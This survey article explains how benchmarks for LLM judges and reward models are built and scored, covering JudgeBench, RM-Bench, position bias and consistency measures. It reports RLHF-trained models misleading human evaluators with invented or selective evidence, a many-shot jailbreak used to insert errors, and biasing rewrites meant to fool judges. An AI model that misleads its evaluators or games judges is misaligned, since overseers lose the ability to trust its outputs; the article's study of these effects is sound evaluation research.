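# Building benchmarks that test judge models across different kinds of reasoning

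## What judge models do and how they are tested

A judge model is a language model that reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Developers use judge models because human evaluators are slow and expensive, and because no simple program can check most of what a chatbot writes. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) presented *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* as the first systematic study of it.

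A reward model also evaluates answers, but does so by giving each one a separate numerical score. When two answers are compared, the one with the higher score counts as the model's choice. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models, which produce only a score, from judge models, which write text and so can give reasons for their verdicts. The reasons a judge model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

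*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes three uses that both kinds of model share. Developers can rank chatbots by giving them all the same questions and counting how often a judge prefers each one's answers. During training, the verdict or score serves as the reward, so the model being trained increasingly gives the kind of answer that is judged favorably. Once a model is in use, it can write many answers to one question, and a judge or reward model picks the one the user sees. Recent work such as *FairJudge* (2026) still puts ranking and training first.

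The unit of a test for judges is the pair, which consists of a question, one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. Take a question that Zheng and colleagues used, which gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). Suppose one answer works out 32 − 18 − 14 and concludes that f(2) = 0, while another, just as tidy, takes 2³ to be 6 and arrives at −8. The label is the record that the answer 0 is the correct one. The tester shows the judge the question and both answers, keeps the label back, and then compares the judge's choice with it. Over many pairs the matches add up to a score. (Testers usually put each pair to the judge twice, with the answers in swapped order, since many judges lean towards one position.)

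Judges need tests of their own because ordinary use rarely exposes their mistakes. Zheng and colleagues include one such mistake in an example meant to show a judge at work. A user asks what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, and then how this affects daily life. One chatbot repeats itself, while another gives three worked examples. GPT-4, the judge, prefers the second answer and calls it "relevant and accurate". The preference is surely right, but GPT-4 does not flag the answer's claim that bond buying may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans, when it tends to lower them.

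The same researchers measured the problem on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 trials, misled by the answers it was shown, even on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 write its own solution first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 in 20. The sample is tiny, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance alone. Padding also misled two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which preferred a needlessly repetitive list to the original in 91.3% of 23 cases.

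Such errors limit everything that depends on the judge. Tan and colleagues cite work on repeated sampling, where a model is more likely to produce at least one right answer as it makes more attempts. The user benefits only if the judge can identify a right answer.

### The first tests: agreement with people

The benchmarks of 2023 mostly took their labels from human preference. MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly across eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, agreement drops to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random choice among the three outcomes.

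Zheng and colleagues concluded from this evidence that a strong judge could stand in for human raters, which seems fair if the goal is to predict what people like. It is weaker evidence that the judge is right, because the voters were not very firm in their choices. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's judgment. Voters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

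FairEval, from *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), also has 80 questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a smaller open model, Vicuna-13B. Three of the researchers marked every item as a win, a tie or a loss, spending about three minutes on each, and the majority opinion became the label. A single annotator matched that majority 71.7% of the time on average, a slightly inflated figure because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. GPT-4 with a plain prompt matched it 52.7% of the time. Because three AI researchers disagreed this often about ordinary chatbot answers, the label is closer to the result of a small poll than to a fact about the answers.

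In *Wider and Deeper LLM Networks are Fairer LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) presented LLMEval-2, a benchmark covering a broad range of tasks, from summarising to programming. They drew its items from 15 existing datasets of human preferences, the kind that developers use to train reward models. Tan and colleagues give its size as 480 items, while Zhang and colleagues count 2,553, presumably the full set. In 482 of the 2,553, almost a fifth, the two answers were hard to tell apart in quality, so neither was the better choice for a judge.

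In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected to preference labels because a label may record only one rater's taste for longer answers. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 items, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that does not. The researchers inspected every item and dropped or rewrote those without an objectively better answer.

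The researchers drew 100 of the items from existing preference data, which they cleaned up, and built the other 319 to mislead judges. In one method, they found a second instruction similar to the original but different in substance. They then paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with a more polished answer to the second. A judge that favors polish will pick the answer to the wrong instruction. They also ran four ChatGPT-based judges on the candidate items and discarded those the judges mostly got right, which makes the set harder for ChatGPT in particular.

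To check LLMBar's labels, two of the researchers who had not written the items judged a sample of 80 and agreed on 94%. Zeng and colleagues compare this with 63% agreement in MT-Bench, but that exaggerates the difference because the 63% includes ties, while the LLMBar judges had to choose between two answers. A closer comparison is MT-Bench's 81% agreement with ties excluded, which is still well below LLMBar's 94%.

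Judges of quite different strength had scored about alike on samples from the three older benchmarks, but LLMBar's firmer labels revealed large differences between them on its misleading part. The best GPT-4 judge reached 82.8% there, compared with 95% agreement between the human experts, while judges built on ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 did barely better than chance. One reward model trained on human preferences chose the right answer only 38.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it had apparently learned to reward the polish itself.

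### Instruction, then correctness, then style

LLMBar deals only with whether an answer does what the user asked. According to Tan and colleagues, a judge should check this first, then whether the answer is factually and logically correct, and only then whether its style is what people like.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true but does not address the question, so the false answer "Barcelona" still ranks above it. "Madrid" ranks above "Barcelona", however charming the argument for Barcelona. Style matters only when choosing between two answers that both name Madrid. The ordering is strict, so no amount of a lower-ranked quality makes up for a failure in a higher-ranked one.

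This is a proposal about how judges should behave, and it is debatable in some cases. For example, an answer that breaks a trivial formatting request but gets a medical dose right is arguably better than one that follows the request but gets the dose wrong. Still, ranking correctness above style is hard to dispute for questions with a definite answer.

Actual judges do not reliably follow this ordering. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities, and then estimated how much each quality counted towards each judge's overall choice. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, which fits the ordering, but the older Gemma-3-27B departed from it by giving more weight to empathy than to correctness. These weights are statistical fits to the judges' choices and need not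 describe what happens inside the models.

Cao and colleagues also found that when two judges picked opposite winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of single qualities, but they agreed only 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. So a good part of the disagreement between judges is about correctness, which may be the part of the ordering that most needs testing, because at least one judge must be mistaken when they disagree about it, unlike with empathy or tone.

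### Why later benchmarks took labels from answer keys

Testing judges on correctness requires correct labels, which human votes don't always provide. Tan and colleagues argue that people can tell fairly easily whether an answer follows an instruction or reads well, but that crowd workers with little time cannot reliably check an intricate proof or a piece of code. The workers instead judge answers by how plausible they look or how long they are, which puts style above correctness.

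In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how badly people can misjudge a model's answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard training method. It rewards a model for answers that people, or a reward model imitating them, would approve. One group of evaluators saw a model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two options correctly answered a question about a long passage. Another group, students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

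| Task | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Before RLHF, the human evaluators were wrong in about a third of cases or more. After RLHF, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but the evaluators approved them more often, and in one setting they were less accurate than random guessing. Some answers now included invented or selectively chosen evidence.

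The programming result comes from training that targeted a known human weakness. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically tried only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The reading experiment with the general reward model did not target such a weakness, and the error rate still rose, though by less. The models were small by later standards, with about seven billion parameters each.

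Crowd votes have a similar defect on easier material. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to give overall ratings to answers (summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) and another to mark specific errors in them. A refusal to answer lowered the overall rating far more than a factual error did. The researchers then varied the tone of the answers and checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Errors in long chains of reasoning take more work to find, so there is little reason to expect crowd workers to do better there.

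People can still provide useful labels. For the reading task used by Wen and colleagues, three to five people per question provided the correct answers, working without a time limit. People's judgments are unreliable when they quickly assess a finished, persuasive answer. An answer key avoids this problem because someone has already worked out the correct result, taking as long as needed, and a program can compare each answer's final result with the key.

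Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on this principle in 2024. They took hard questions with known answers, had one model answer each of them several times, and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one, which gave 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Since the same model wrote both answers in a pair, they differ little in style, and the judge has to choose between them mainly on correctness. Xu and colleagues used the same method in 2025 to build the 1,483 pairs of ReasoningJudgeBench. Both benchmarks use outcome labels, which depend only on whether the final answer matches the key.

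The method limits a benchmark to tasks with a final answer that can be compared with a key. Xu and colleagues note that many complex tasks, such as writing a long report, have no such answer, and that developers most need a good judge for these tasks.

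## Turning a question dataset into pairs of answers

Tan and colleagues drew the questions for JudgeBench from several existing datasets. Their steps for turning these questions into pairs of answers are easiest to follow for the knowledge questions, where they give a count at nearly every stage.

### The JudgeBench procedure

The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of 12,032 college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options per question. Tan and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from each discipline, 1,400 in all, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each one five times. GPT-4o is the generator, the model that writes the answers the judge compares. Language models generate text partly at random, so the five attempts can end in different answers. They prompted GPT-4o to think step by step, guess if it could not decide, and finish by writing the letter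 of its choice five times in a row, as in "CCCCC".

The repeated letter lets a program grade each answer by finding the last run of five identical capitals and comparing that letter with the key. Tan and colleagues then dropped every question that GPT-4o had answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time, since each pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer. That left 347 mixed-outcome questions, about a quarter of the 1,400. After forming the pairs, they randomly drew 11 per discipline, which gave the final 154.

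The same method produced 98 pairs on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding from other source datasets, bringing the total to 350. Tan and colleagues also ran the procedure with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator, which produced a second set of 270 pairs. Claude gave both correct and incorrect answers to only 233 of the 1,400 knowledge questions.

### Catching format errors

Mechanical grading can mark a correct answer as wrong. One MMLU-Pro question asks which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right. GPT-4o's reasoning reached the correct option, I (the left lateral pterygoid), but it wrote its final answer as "IIIIi", with a lowercase last letter. The grading program looked for five capital letters in a row, found none, and marked the answer incorrect. In a pair, this answer would have been matched with another correct one, and a judge could have agreed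 with the label just by noticing the typo.

Tan and colleagues therefore graded the answers to the knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions a second time. They gave a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, the question, the answer and the key, and asked whether the answer was correct regardless of its format. This is much easier than solving the question, because the model can see the key. They discarded any answer on which the program and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, and inspected the disagreements by hand, finding that format errors were the cause. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the two checkers agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's 7,000 answers and 99.5% of Claude's.

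The disagreement rate of 2.3% amounts to about 160 answers, and GPT-4o had only 347 mixed-outcome questions. If GPT-4o gives five correct answers to a question and one with a formatting error, the program counts the question as mixed-outcome. Errors could therefore have been fairly common among the pairs even though they were rare among the answers.

Removing answers in the wrong format makes sense because pairs containing them would test attention to formatting, and the benchmark is meant to test reasoning. There is still an argument for letting such answers lose, since Tan and colleagues rank following instructions above correctness. The second check cannot detect a mistake in the answer key, or a correct letter that the generator reached by faulty reasoning.

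### More samples and matched lengths

For ReasoningJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question, rather than five, from GPT-4o. Of the possible pairs for each question, they kept the one whose answers were closest in length.

An invented question asks what an item costs after a shop raises its $80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. The correct answer is $75. Suppose that 13 of GPT-4o's 20 answers go from $80 to $100 to $75, while the other seven reason that the two changes cancel out and give $80. The question stays because it has both correct and incorrect answers, which can be paired in 13 × 7 = 91 ways. If the closest match in length is a correct answer of 118 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an incorrect one of 117, those two become the pair. If all 20 answers had been $75, the question would have dropped out because it had no incorrect answer.

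Sampling more answers per question keeps more questions in the dataset, because each question needs at least one correct and one incorrect answer to form a pair. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of getting both in n independent attempts is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a question the model gets right 95% of the time, this is 23% with five attempts and 64% with 20. ReasoningJudgeBench can therefore include more questions that GPT-4o only occasionally gets wrong. The larger sample also makes length matching practical, since five answers allow at most six pairs per question and 20 allow up to 100.

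Length matters because judges tend to prefer longer answers. JudgeBench does not match answers by length, yet its correct answers average 562 tokens and its incorrect ones 561. Tan and colleagues conclude that their method effectively removes length as a factor. The averages only partly support this, because they could be equal even if the correct answer were usually a little longer and occasionally much shorter. A judge that always picked the longer answer would then beat chance. Choosing the pair closest in length for each question limits the difference within every pair, but it does not ensure that the correct answer is longer half the time.

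A pair from ReasoningJudgeBench shows how similar two answers from one model can be. The question, from a mathematics competition, asks for the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. Both answers write the numerals as b + 7 and 9b + 7, call the quotient k, and derive b = 7(k − 1)/(9 − k). Both then try values of k in turn and find b = 21 at k = 7. The incorrect answer stops there and gives 21, while the correct one goes on to k = 8, finds b = 49 and gives 70. There is no sign of the omission in the incorrect answer's tone or layout, so a judge has to notice the missing case.

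GPT-4o's answers yielded only 15 usable pairs from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the competition this problem comes from. Xu and colleagues added answers from a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, to the mathematics split of ReasoningJudgeBench.

### Why both answers come from one generator

Tan and colleagues generate both answers in each pair with the same model, although it would be simpler to collect answers from several models and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. They give three reasons. A weak model's mistakes may be too easy to spot. Models also have recognisable styles, so a judge may choose by style without checking the content. Finally, judges tend to favor answers from their own model, which would help some judges and hurt others for reasons unrelated to skill. However, pairs generated by one model may be unusually hard for that model to judge.

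A difference in style between the two answers is a problem for a benchmark when it correlates with correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that earlier benchmarks often saved money by taking the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well by recognising the strong model's style.

The mathematics part of *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, has a similar weakness. It pairs human-written reference solutions with incorrect answers from a version of GPT-4. *AceMath* (2024) notes that the human-written solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than a model's. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) relays a related concern that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps. A judge could do well by picking the shorter answer without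 checking the mathematics.

It is uncertain how much this clue contributes to the high scores on RewardBench. *AceMath* offers it as a partial explanation for accuracies above 95%, while Tan and colleagues suspect that reward models had seen the data in training. A later benchmark, RewardMATH, replaced the human solutions with versions rewritten by GPT-4 and paired each with nine incorrect answers. Most reward models scored about 30% or lower on it. This drop does not measure the effect of the style clue alone, because adding more answers also lowers scores. A random guess is right half the time with two answers and a tenth of the time with ten.

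Pairs of answers from different models can still be useful, because developers who rank chatbots compare such answers and need a judge that can cope with differences in style. For a benchmark of questions with images, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, sampled answers from four models and made same-model pairs and cross-model pairs as separate tasks. In their view, the cross-model pairs test whether a judge can handle varied styles, and the same-model pairs test whether it can find a subtle flaw when both answers have a similar style. If each model supplied correct and incorrect answers equally often, its style would distract the judge without revealing the label, but that balance is hard to achieve when the models differ in strength.

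Chen and colleagues instead varied length on purpose in 1,610 of their 3,712 pairs, making the correct answer sometimes the longer one and sometimes the shorter. In the most extreme cases, the correct answer is a bare "Final Answer: X" and the incorrect one is a full chain of reasoning. Such pairs can expose a judge's preference for long answers. Matching lengths keeps that preference from affecting the score but leaves it untested.

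### Putting an error into a good answer

A researcher can also create the incorrect answer by altering a correct one. For the chat questions in RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a good answer, then used a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt full of examples of the unwanted behaviour, to make the model insert factual errors. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and that the altered version contained an error. Fewer than 200 of the 519 questions remained after these checks.

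The change can be as small as one word. In one example, an answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and its altered copy replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the two answers almost the same score, 4.48 and 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, much as in JudgeBench. RM-Bench therefore allows a rough comparison of the two methods. These are the average lengths, in tokens, of the answers in GPT-4o's usual detailed and formatted style:

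| Part of RM-Bench | Source of the incorrect answer | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Inserted error | 423 | 489 |
| Mathematics | Repeated sampling | 720 | 720 |
| Code | Repeated sampling | 664 | 658 |

The answers with inserted errors are about 16% longer than the originals, while the sampled answers are almost equal in length. The subject matter also differs, so the method may not be the only cause. Still, the comparison suggests that using one model for both answers is not enough to equalise their length if the model writes them under different instructions.

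Liu and colleagues deliberately varied style by having GPT-4o produce two more versions of each answer, one without formatting and one cut down to the key information. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine pairs per question. When the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model, chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing.

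Code is well suited to inserted errors because a test can confirm that the program no longer works. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented HumanEvalPack, which is based on 164 short programming problems with solutions in six languages. They added one bug by hand to each solution, 984 in total, so that the program still runs but fails at least one test. One problem asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The buggy version lacks "abs", the function that removes a minus sign. Without it, the distance between 2 and 7 can come out as −5, which is below any positive threshold, so the program wrongly reports that the numbers are close.

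Muennighoff and colleagues designed these programs to test code repair. *RewardBench* turned them into pairs by labelling the working version correct and the buggy version incorrect. This makes the judge's task easier than finding a bug in a single program. The two versions differ in one small place, so comparing them shows where the bug must be, and the judge only has to decide which version of that line is right. A judge trained on the original solutions might also recognise them.

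Inserted bugs may also differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared bugs inserted by paid contractors with bugs that human raters had found in code written by a model. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average, but they were not representative of the errors that models naturally make. The natural bugs were easier partly because the researchers had selected ones that a rater had already spotted. A judge's score on inserted bugs is therefore an uncertain guide to how well it would catch a model's own mistakes.

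Inserting errors creates a useful kind of pair that outcome labels cannot. Chen and colleagues took fairly easy questions that several models answered correctly, and added a flaw to the reasoning of one answer without changing its final result. The flaw might be a misread image, an invalid step of logic or a small slip such as a wrong unit. Because both answers match the key, the 738 pairs test whether a judge examines the reasoning.

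### Adding biasing text to existing pairs

In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBench-Pro from JudgeBench by making the incorrect answers more tempting. BiasScope is an automated method for finding biases in judge models, such as a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. For each of the 620 JudgeBench pairs (350 from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude), they used a language model to rewrite the incorrect answer in ten ways. Each rewrite was meant to appeal to a particular bias without correcting the answer.

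This gave 6,200 new pairs. Lai and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, judge each pair with the answers in both orders, and kept only the 1,341 pairs that it got wrong both times. Four researchers then checked these and removed 163 in which the two answers reached the same result. The remaining 1,178 pairs make up JudgeBench-Pro.

Lai and colleagues tested five strong models on the benchmark, and four did no better than guessing. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the pairs, while the best model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was wrong on 20.4%. The selection step inflates these error rates, because every pair in the benchmark had already misled one judge, Qwen3-32B. The results show that some biasing text misleads other judges too, but not how often such text works in general.

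The rewriting also brings back differences that the JudgeBench procedure had removed. The new incorrect answers are 8.4% longer than the old ones, which Lai and colleagues consider acceptable. In a separate experiment on RewardBench, they tested whether length explained the effect of their rewrites. Rewriting made the incorrect answers about a third longer and raised a small Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. Shortening the rewritten answers to roughly the original length lowered the error rate to 27.9%. They take the small remaining increase of 3 percentage points as evidence that length is not the whole explanation. But shortening an answer may also remove some of the biasing text, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of length from the effect of that text.

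Each pair in JudgeBench-Pro also involves two models, one that wrote the correct answer and another that rewrote the incorrect one. The extra text is always in the incorrect answer, so a judge trained on pairs like these could learn to choose the plainer answer and score well without checking whether either is correct.

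## Scoring a judge: answer order, ties and the level of chance

The main complication in scoring a judge's verdicts on pairs of answers is position bias, the judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the order.

The direction of the bias differs between judges. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that compare speech recordings, SpeechJudge favored the second recording and Qwen2.5-Omni favored the first. SpeechJudge's accuracy differed by 29.4 percentage points on average depending on whether the correct recording came first or second. A single model's bias can also vary with the question it is given. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes two studies of a model named Jev. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in the other, but Jev favored the second item in only one of them and had almost no overall lean in the other.

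A test that shows each pair in only one order can make this bias look like skill. CALM, a collection of bias tests for judges, always placed the better answer first, so a judge that favored the first answer would look accurate. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reused CALM's data and shuffled the order for this reason. Shuffling stops the bias from inflating the average, but it does not show which verdicts depended on the order. Identifying those verdicts requires showing every pair in both orders, as JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench do.

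### Three measures of the same verdicts

Two verdicts per pair allow three different scores:

- Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the correct answer in both orders.
- Consistency is the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer in both orders, right or wrong.
- Single-order accuracy is the share of individual verdicts that are correct, averaged over the two orders.

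The headline score of both benchmarks is consistent accuracy. The three measures are closely related. Suppose that the judge never declares a tie and that every output contains a verdict. Each pair then falls into one of three groups: the judge is right twice (a share C of the pairs), wrong twice (W), or picks a different answer each time (I). Consistency is S = C + W, so I = 1 − S. On an inconsistent pair, exactly one of the two verdicts is correct, because the judge has picked each answer once. Such pairs therefore add half their share to single-order accuracy:

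A = C + (1 − S)/2

For example, a judge that sees 100 pairs in both orders might be right both times on 45, wrong both times on 28 and inconsistent on 27. Of its 200 verdicts, 90 + 27 = 117 are correct, so its single-order accuracy is 58.5%, while its consistent accuracy is 45%. The formula can also be written as A = 1/2 + (C − W)/2, so a judge beats 50% on single verdicts exactly when it is right both times on more pairs than it is wrong both times.

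The identity holds for the results in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gives all three measures for seven judges on its own benchmark. Calculating single-order accuracy from the other two measures reproduces the published figure for every judge, to two decimal places.

### What a guesser scores

A judge with no ability to tell correct from incorrect answers gets half of its single verdicts right. Its consistent accuracy depends on how it guesses:

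| Way of guessing | Consistent accuracy | Consistency | Single-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fresh coin for each verdict | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses from content alone, ignoring order | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If a judge must pick the correct answer in both orders to get credit for a pair, one that guesses at random each time scores ¼ on average. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0, because it is right in only one of the two orders. A judge that ignores order and picks, for example, whichever answer has more commas scores ½ if commas are unrelated to correctness, because swapping the answers doesn't change its choice.

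A judge without skill is right in both orders as often as it is wrong in both, so its consistent accuracy is half its consistency. The chance level under the two-order rule therefore depends on the judge's consistency. It is 35% for a judge with 70% consistency and 45% for one with 90%.

Tan and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as the score for random guessing throughout. GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 50.86% on JudgeBench, and they describe it as no better than a random guesser. That is true only if GPT-4o never changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. If it changed its verdict on a quarter of the pairs, for example, its single-order accuracy was about 63%, well above chance.

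The same baseline makes weak judges look worse than they are. Tan and colleagues report that nearly all the judges fine-tuned for the task scored significantly below random. Two of these, JudgeLM-7B and JudgeLM-13B, scored 25.14% and 26.86%, and both were inconsistent on more than half of the pairs. Coin tossing would produce about the same results, so there is no evidence that these judges systematically preferred wrong answers. Mistral-7B with a plain prompt scored only 7.43%, mostly because of position bias. It picked the first answer in 624 of its 700 verdicts. Picking the same answer in both orders requires one vote for the first position and one for the second, so at most 76 of the 350 pairs could be consistent.

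The choice of measure also affects comparisons between judges and reward models. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect the result and its chance level is 50%. Tan and colleagues found that reward models, at 59% to 64% on JudgeBench, generally outperformed judges. Two fine-tuned judges from the developer Skywork can be compared with them exactly, because they produced no ties or invalid outputs. The smaller judge, built on Llama-3.1-8B, has a consistent accuracy of 53.43% and was inconsistent on 18.86% of pairs, so 62.9% of its single verdicts were correct. Skywork's reward model of the same size scored 62.29%. The larger judge, built on the 70B version, has a consistent accuracy of 57.43%, but 66.6% of its single verdicts were correct, which is higher than every reward model's score in the test. The reward models' advantage over these two judges is therefore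 largely due to order not affecting their scores.

A model can be almost unaffected by answer order and still be a poor judge. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a model that chooses between answers by comparing numerical representations of the texts. It changed its decision on only 0.02% of items when the order changed, and its scores were exactly tied in every such case. Yet it got only 47.5% right on JudgeBench, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary text-writing judge, got 61.1% right on JudgeBench but changed its verdict on 21.9% of items across the benchmarks in the study. Nandakishore did not apply the two-order rule. If Qwen3-8B changed its verdict equally often on JudgeBench, its consistent accuracy there would be about 50%, close to the other model's result.

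### Ties and outputs without a verdict

Some judges may call a tie, although every JudgeBench pair has a correct and an incorrect answer. Tan and colleagues combine the two verdicts as follows:

| One order | Other order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct |
| Correct answer | Tie | Correct |
| Incorrect answer | Tie | Incorrect |
| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Incorrect |
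| Tie | Tie | Incorrect |
| Incorrect answer | Incorrect answer | Incorrect |

Xu and colleagues follow the same rule for judges that allow ties. The rule counts a judge as correct if it calls a tie in one order and picks the correct answer in the other, which raises the score available by guessing. A judge that chooses at random among the correct answer, the incorrect answer and a tie has nine equally likely combinations of verdicts. Three of them count as correct, so it scores 33% on average, compared with 25% for a random guesser that can't call a tie.

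Calling ties too often lowers a judge's score. PandaLM, an early fine-tuned judge, called a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments on JudgeBench, gave no usable verdict in another 62, and scored 13.14%. A random guesser that called ties and failed to give a verdict at the same rates, independently in each answer order, would score about 17%. PandaLM could also read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Tan and colleagues cut off the beginnings of long answers. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge answers it could read in full.

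A judge may also fail to give a readable verdict. One version of the judge Prometheus 2 failed in this way in 246 of 700 cases, with outputs such as "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". (The paper's text gives 215, but the counts in its table add up to 700 only with 246.) Counting such outputs as errors is reasonable when testing whether the judge works as delivered, but it understates the judge's ability to recognise correct answers, which a different prompt or a more lenient parser might reveal.

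The identity also fails in these cases. Xu and colleagues report that JudgeLRM-7B has systematic problems with its output format. Its published figures on ReasoningJudgeBench, 11.87% consistent accuracy and 54.28% consistency, would imply a single-order accuracy of 35%, meaning it chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. Missing verdicts are a likelier explanation, and a tester should report how many there were.

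### Training a judge to ignore order

Xu and colleagues developed a training method, EIS-GRPO, to make judges less sensitive to answer order. During training, the judge writes 16 judgments of each pair in each order. The method rewards correct verdicts by comparing each judgment both with the others in the same order and with all 32, so that the judge learns to treat the two orders as the same task. They applied it to an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, and called the result J4R-7B.

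On ReasoningJudgeBench, J4R-7B has a consistent accuracy of 45.04%, up from 37.76% before training. The first two columns below are Xu and colleagues' published figures. The last two are not in their paper but follow from the identity, assuming every output contained a verdict. Their prompt for these judges does not allow ties.

| Judge | Consistent accuracy | Consistency | Wrong in both orders (calculated) | Single-order accuracy (calculated) |
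|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 73.10% | 87.53% | 14.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.68% | 81.73% | 22.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.53% | 72.89% | 14.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.25% | 73.50% | 28.3% | 58.5% |
| J4R-7B | 45.04% | 80.98% | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| CompassJudger-7B | 37.76% | 67.16% | 29.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 30.48% | 50.51% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

The training raised consistent accuracy by 7.3 points but single-order accuracy by only 0.4. J4R-7B reaches the same verdict in both orders much more often than CompassJudger-7B did, but only slightly more than half of the net increase in matching verdicts came from correct ones. The rest came from pairs it judged wrongly in both orders. GPT-4o has almost the same consistent accuracy as J4R-7B, but its single-order accuracy is about four points higher. GPT-4.1-nano trails J4R-7B by almost 15 points in consistent accuracy but matches it in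 single-order accuracy.

A second table in the paper gives slightly different figures for the same two judges. The gain there is 1.4 points, which is still small enough to be chance with 1,483 pairs. The same table includes six other ways of training CompassJudger-7B or arranging its training data. Across the original judge and all its trained versions, consistent accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench ranges from 33.0% to 45.0%, while calculated single-order accuracy stays between 53.0% and 54.8%. The training methods therefore differ on this benchmark almost entirely in how consistent they make the judge.

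Results on JudgeBench are similar, with consistent accuracy rising from 49.14% to 56.86% and single-order accuracy from about 64.7% to 66.3%. The newly consistent verdicts were correct somewhat more often here, about 63% of the time on balance.

The training still has some value, because a developer can ask J4R-7B about a pair once and be fairly sure that the other order would have given the same verdict. But the results are weak evidence that the model became better at recognising sound reasoning, even though a reader would naturally interpret a rise in accuracy that way.

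Consistency and accuracy can also rise together. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, written reasoning raised consistency from 76.4% to 96.4% and accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%, a 19-point gain in accuracy that more consistent guessing could not produce.

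### Should an inconsistent verdict count as an error?

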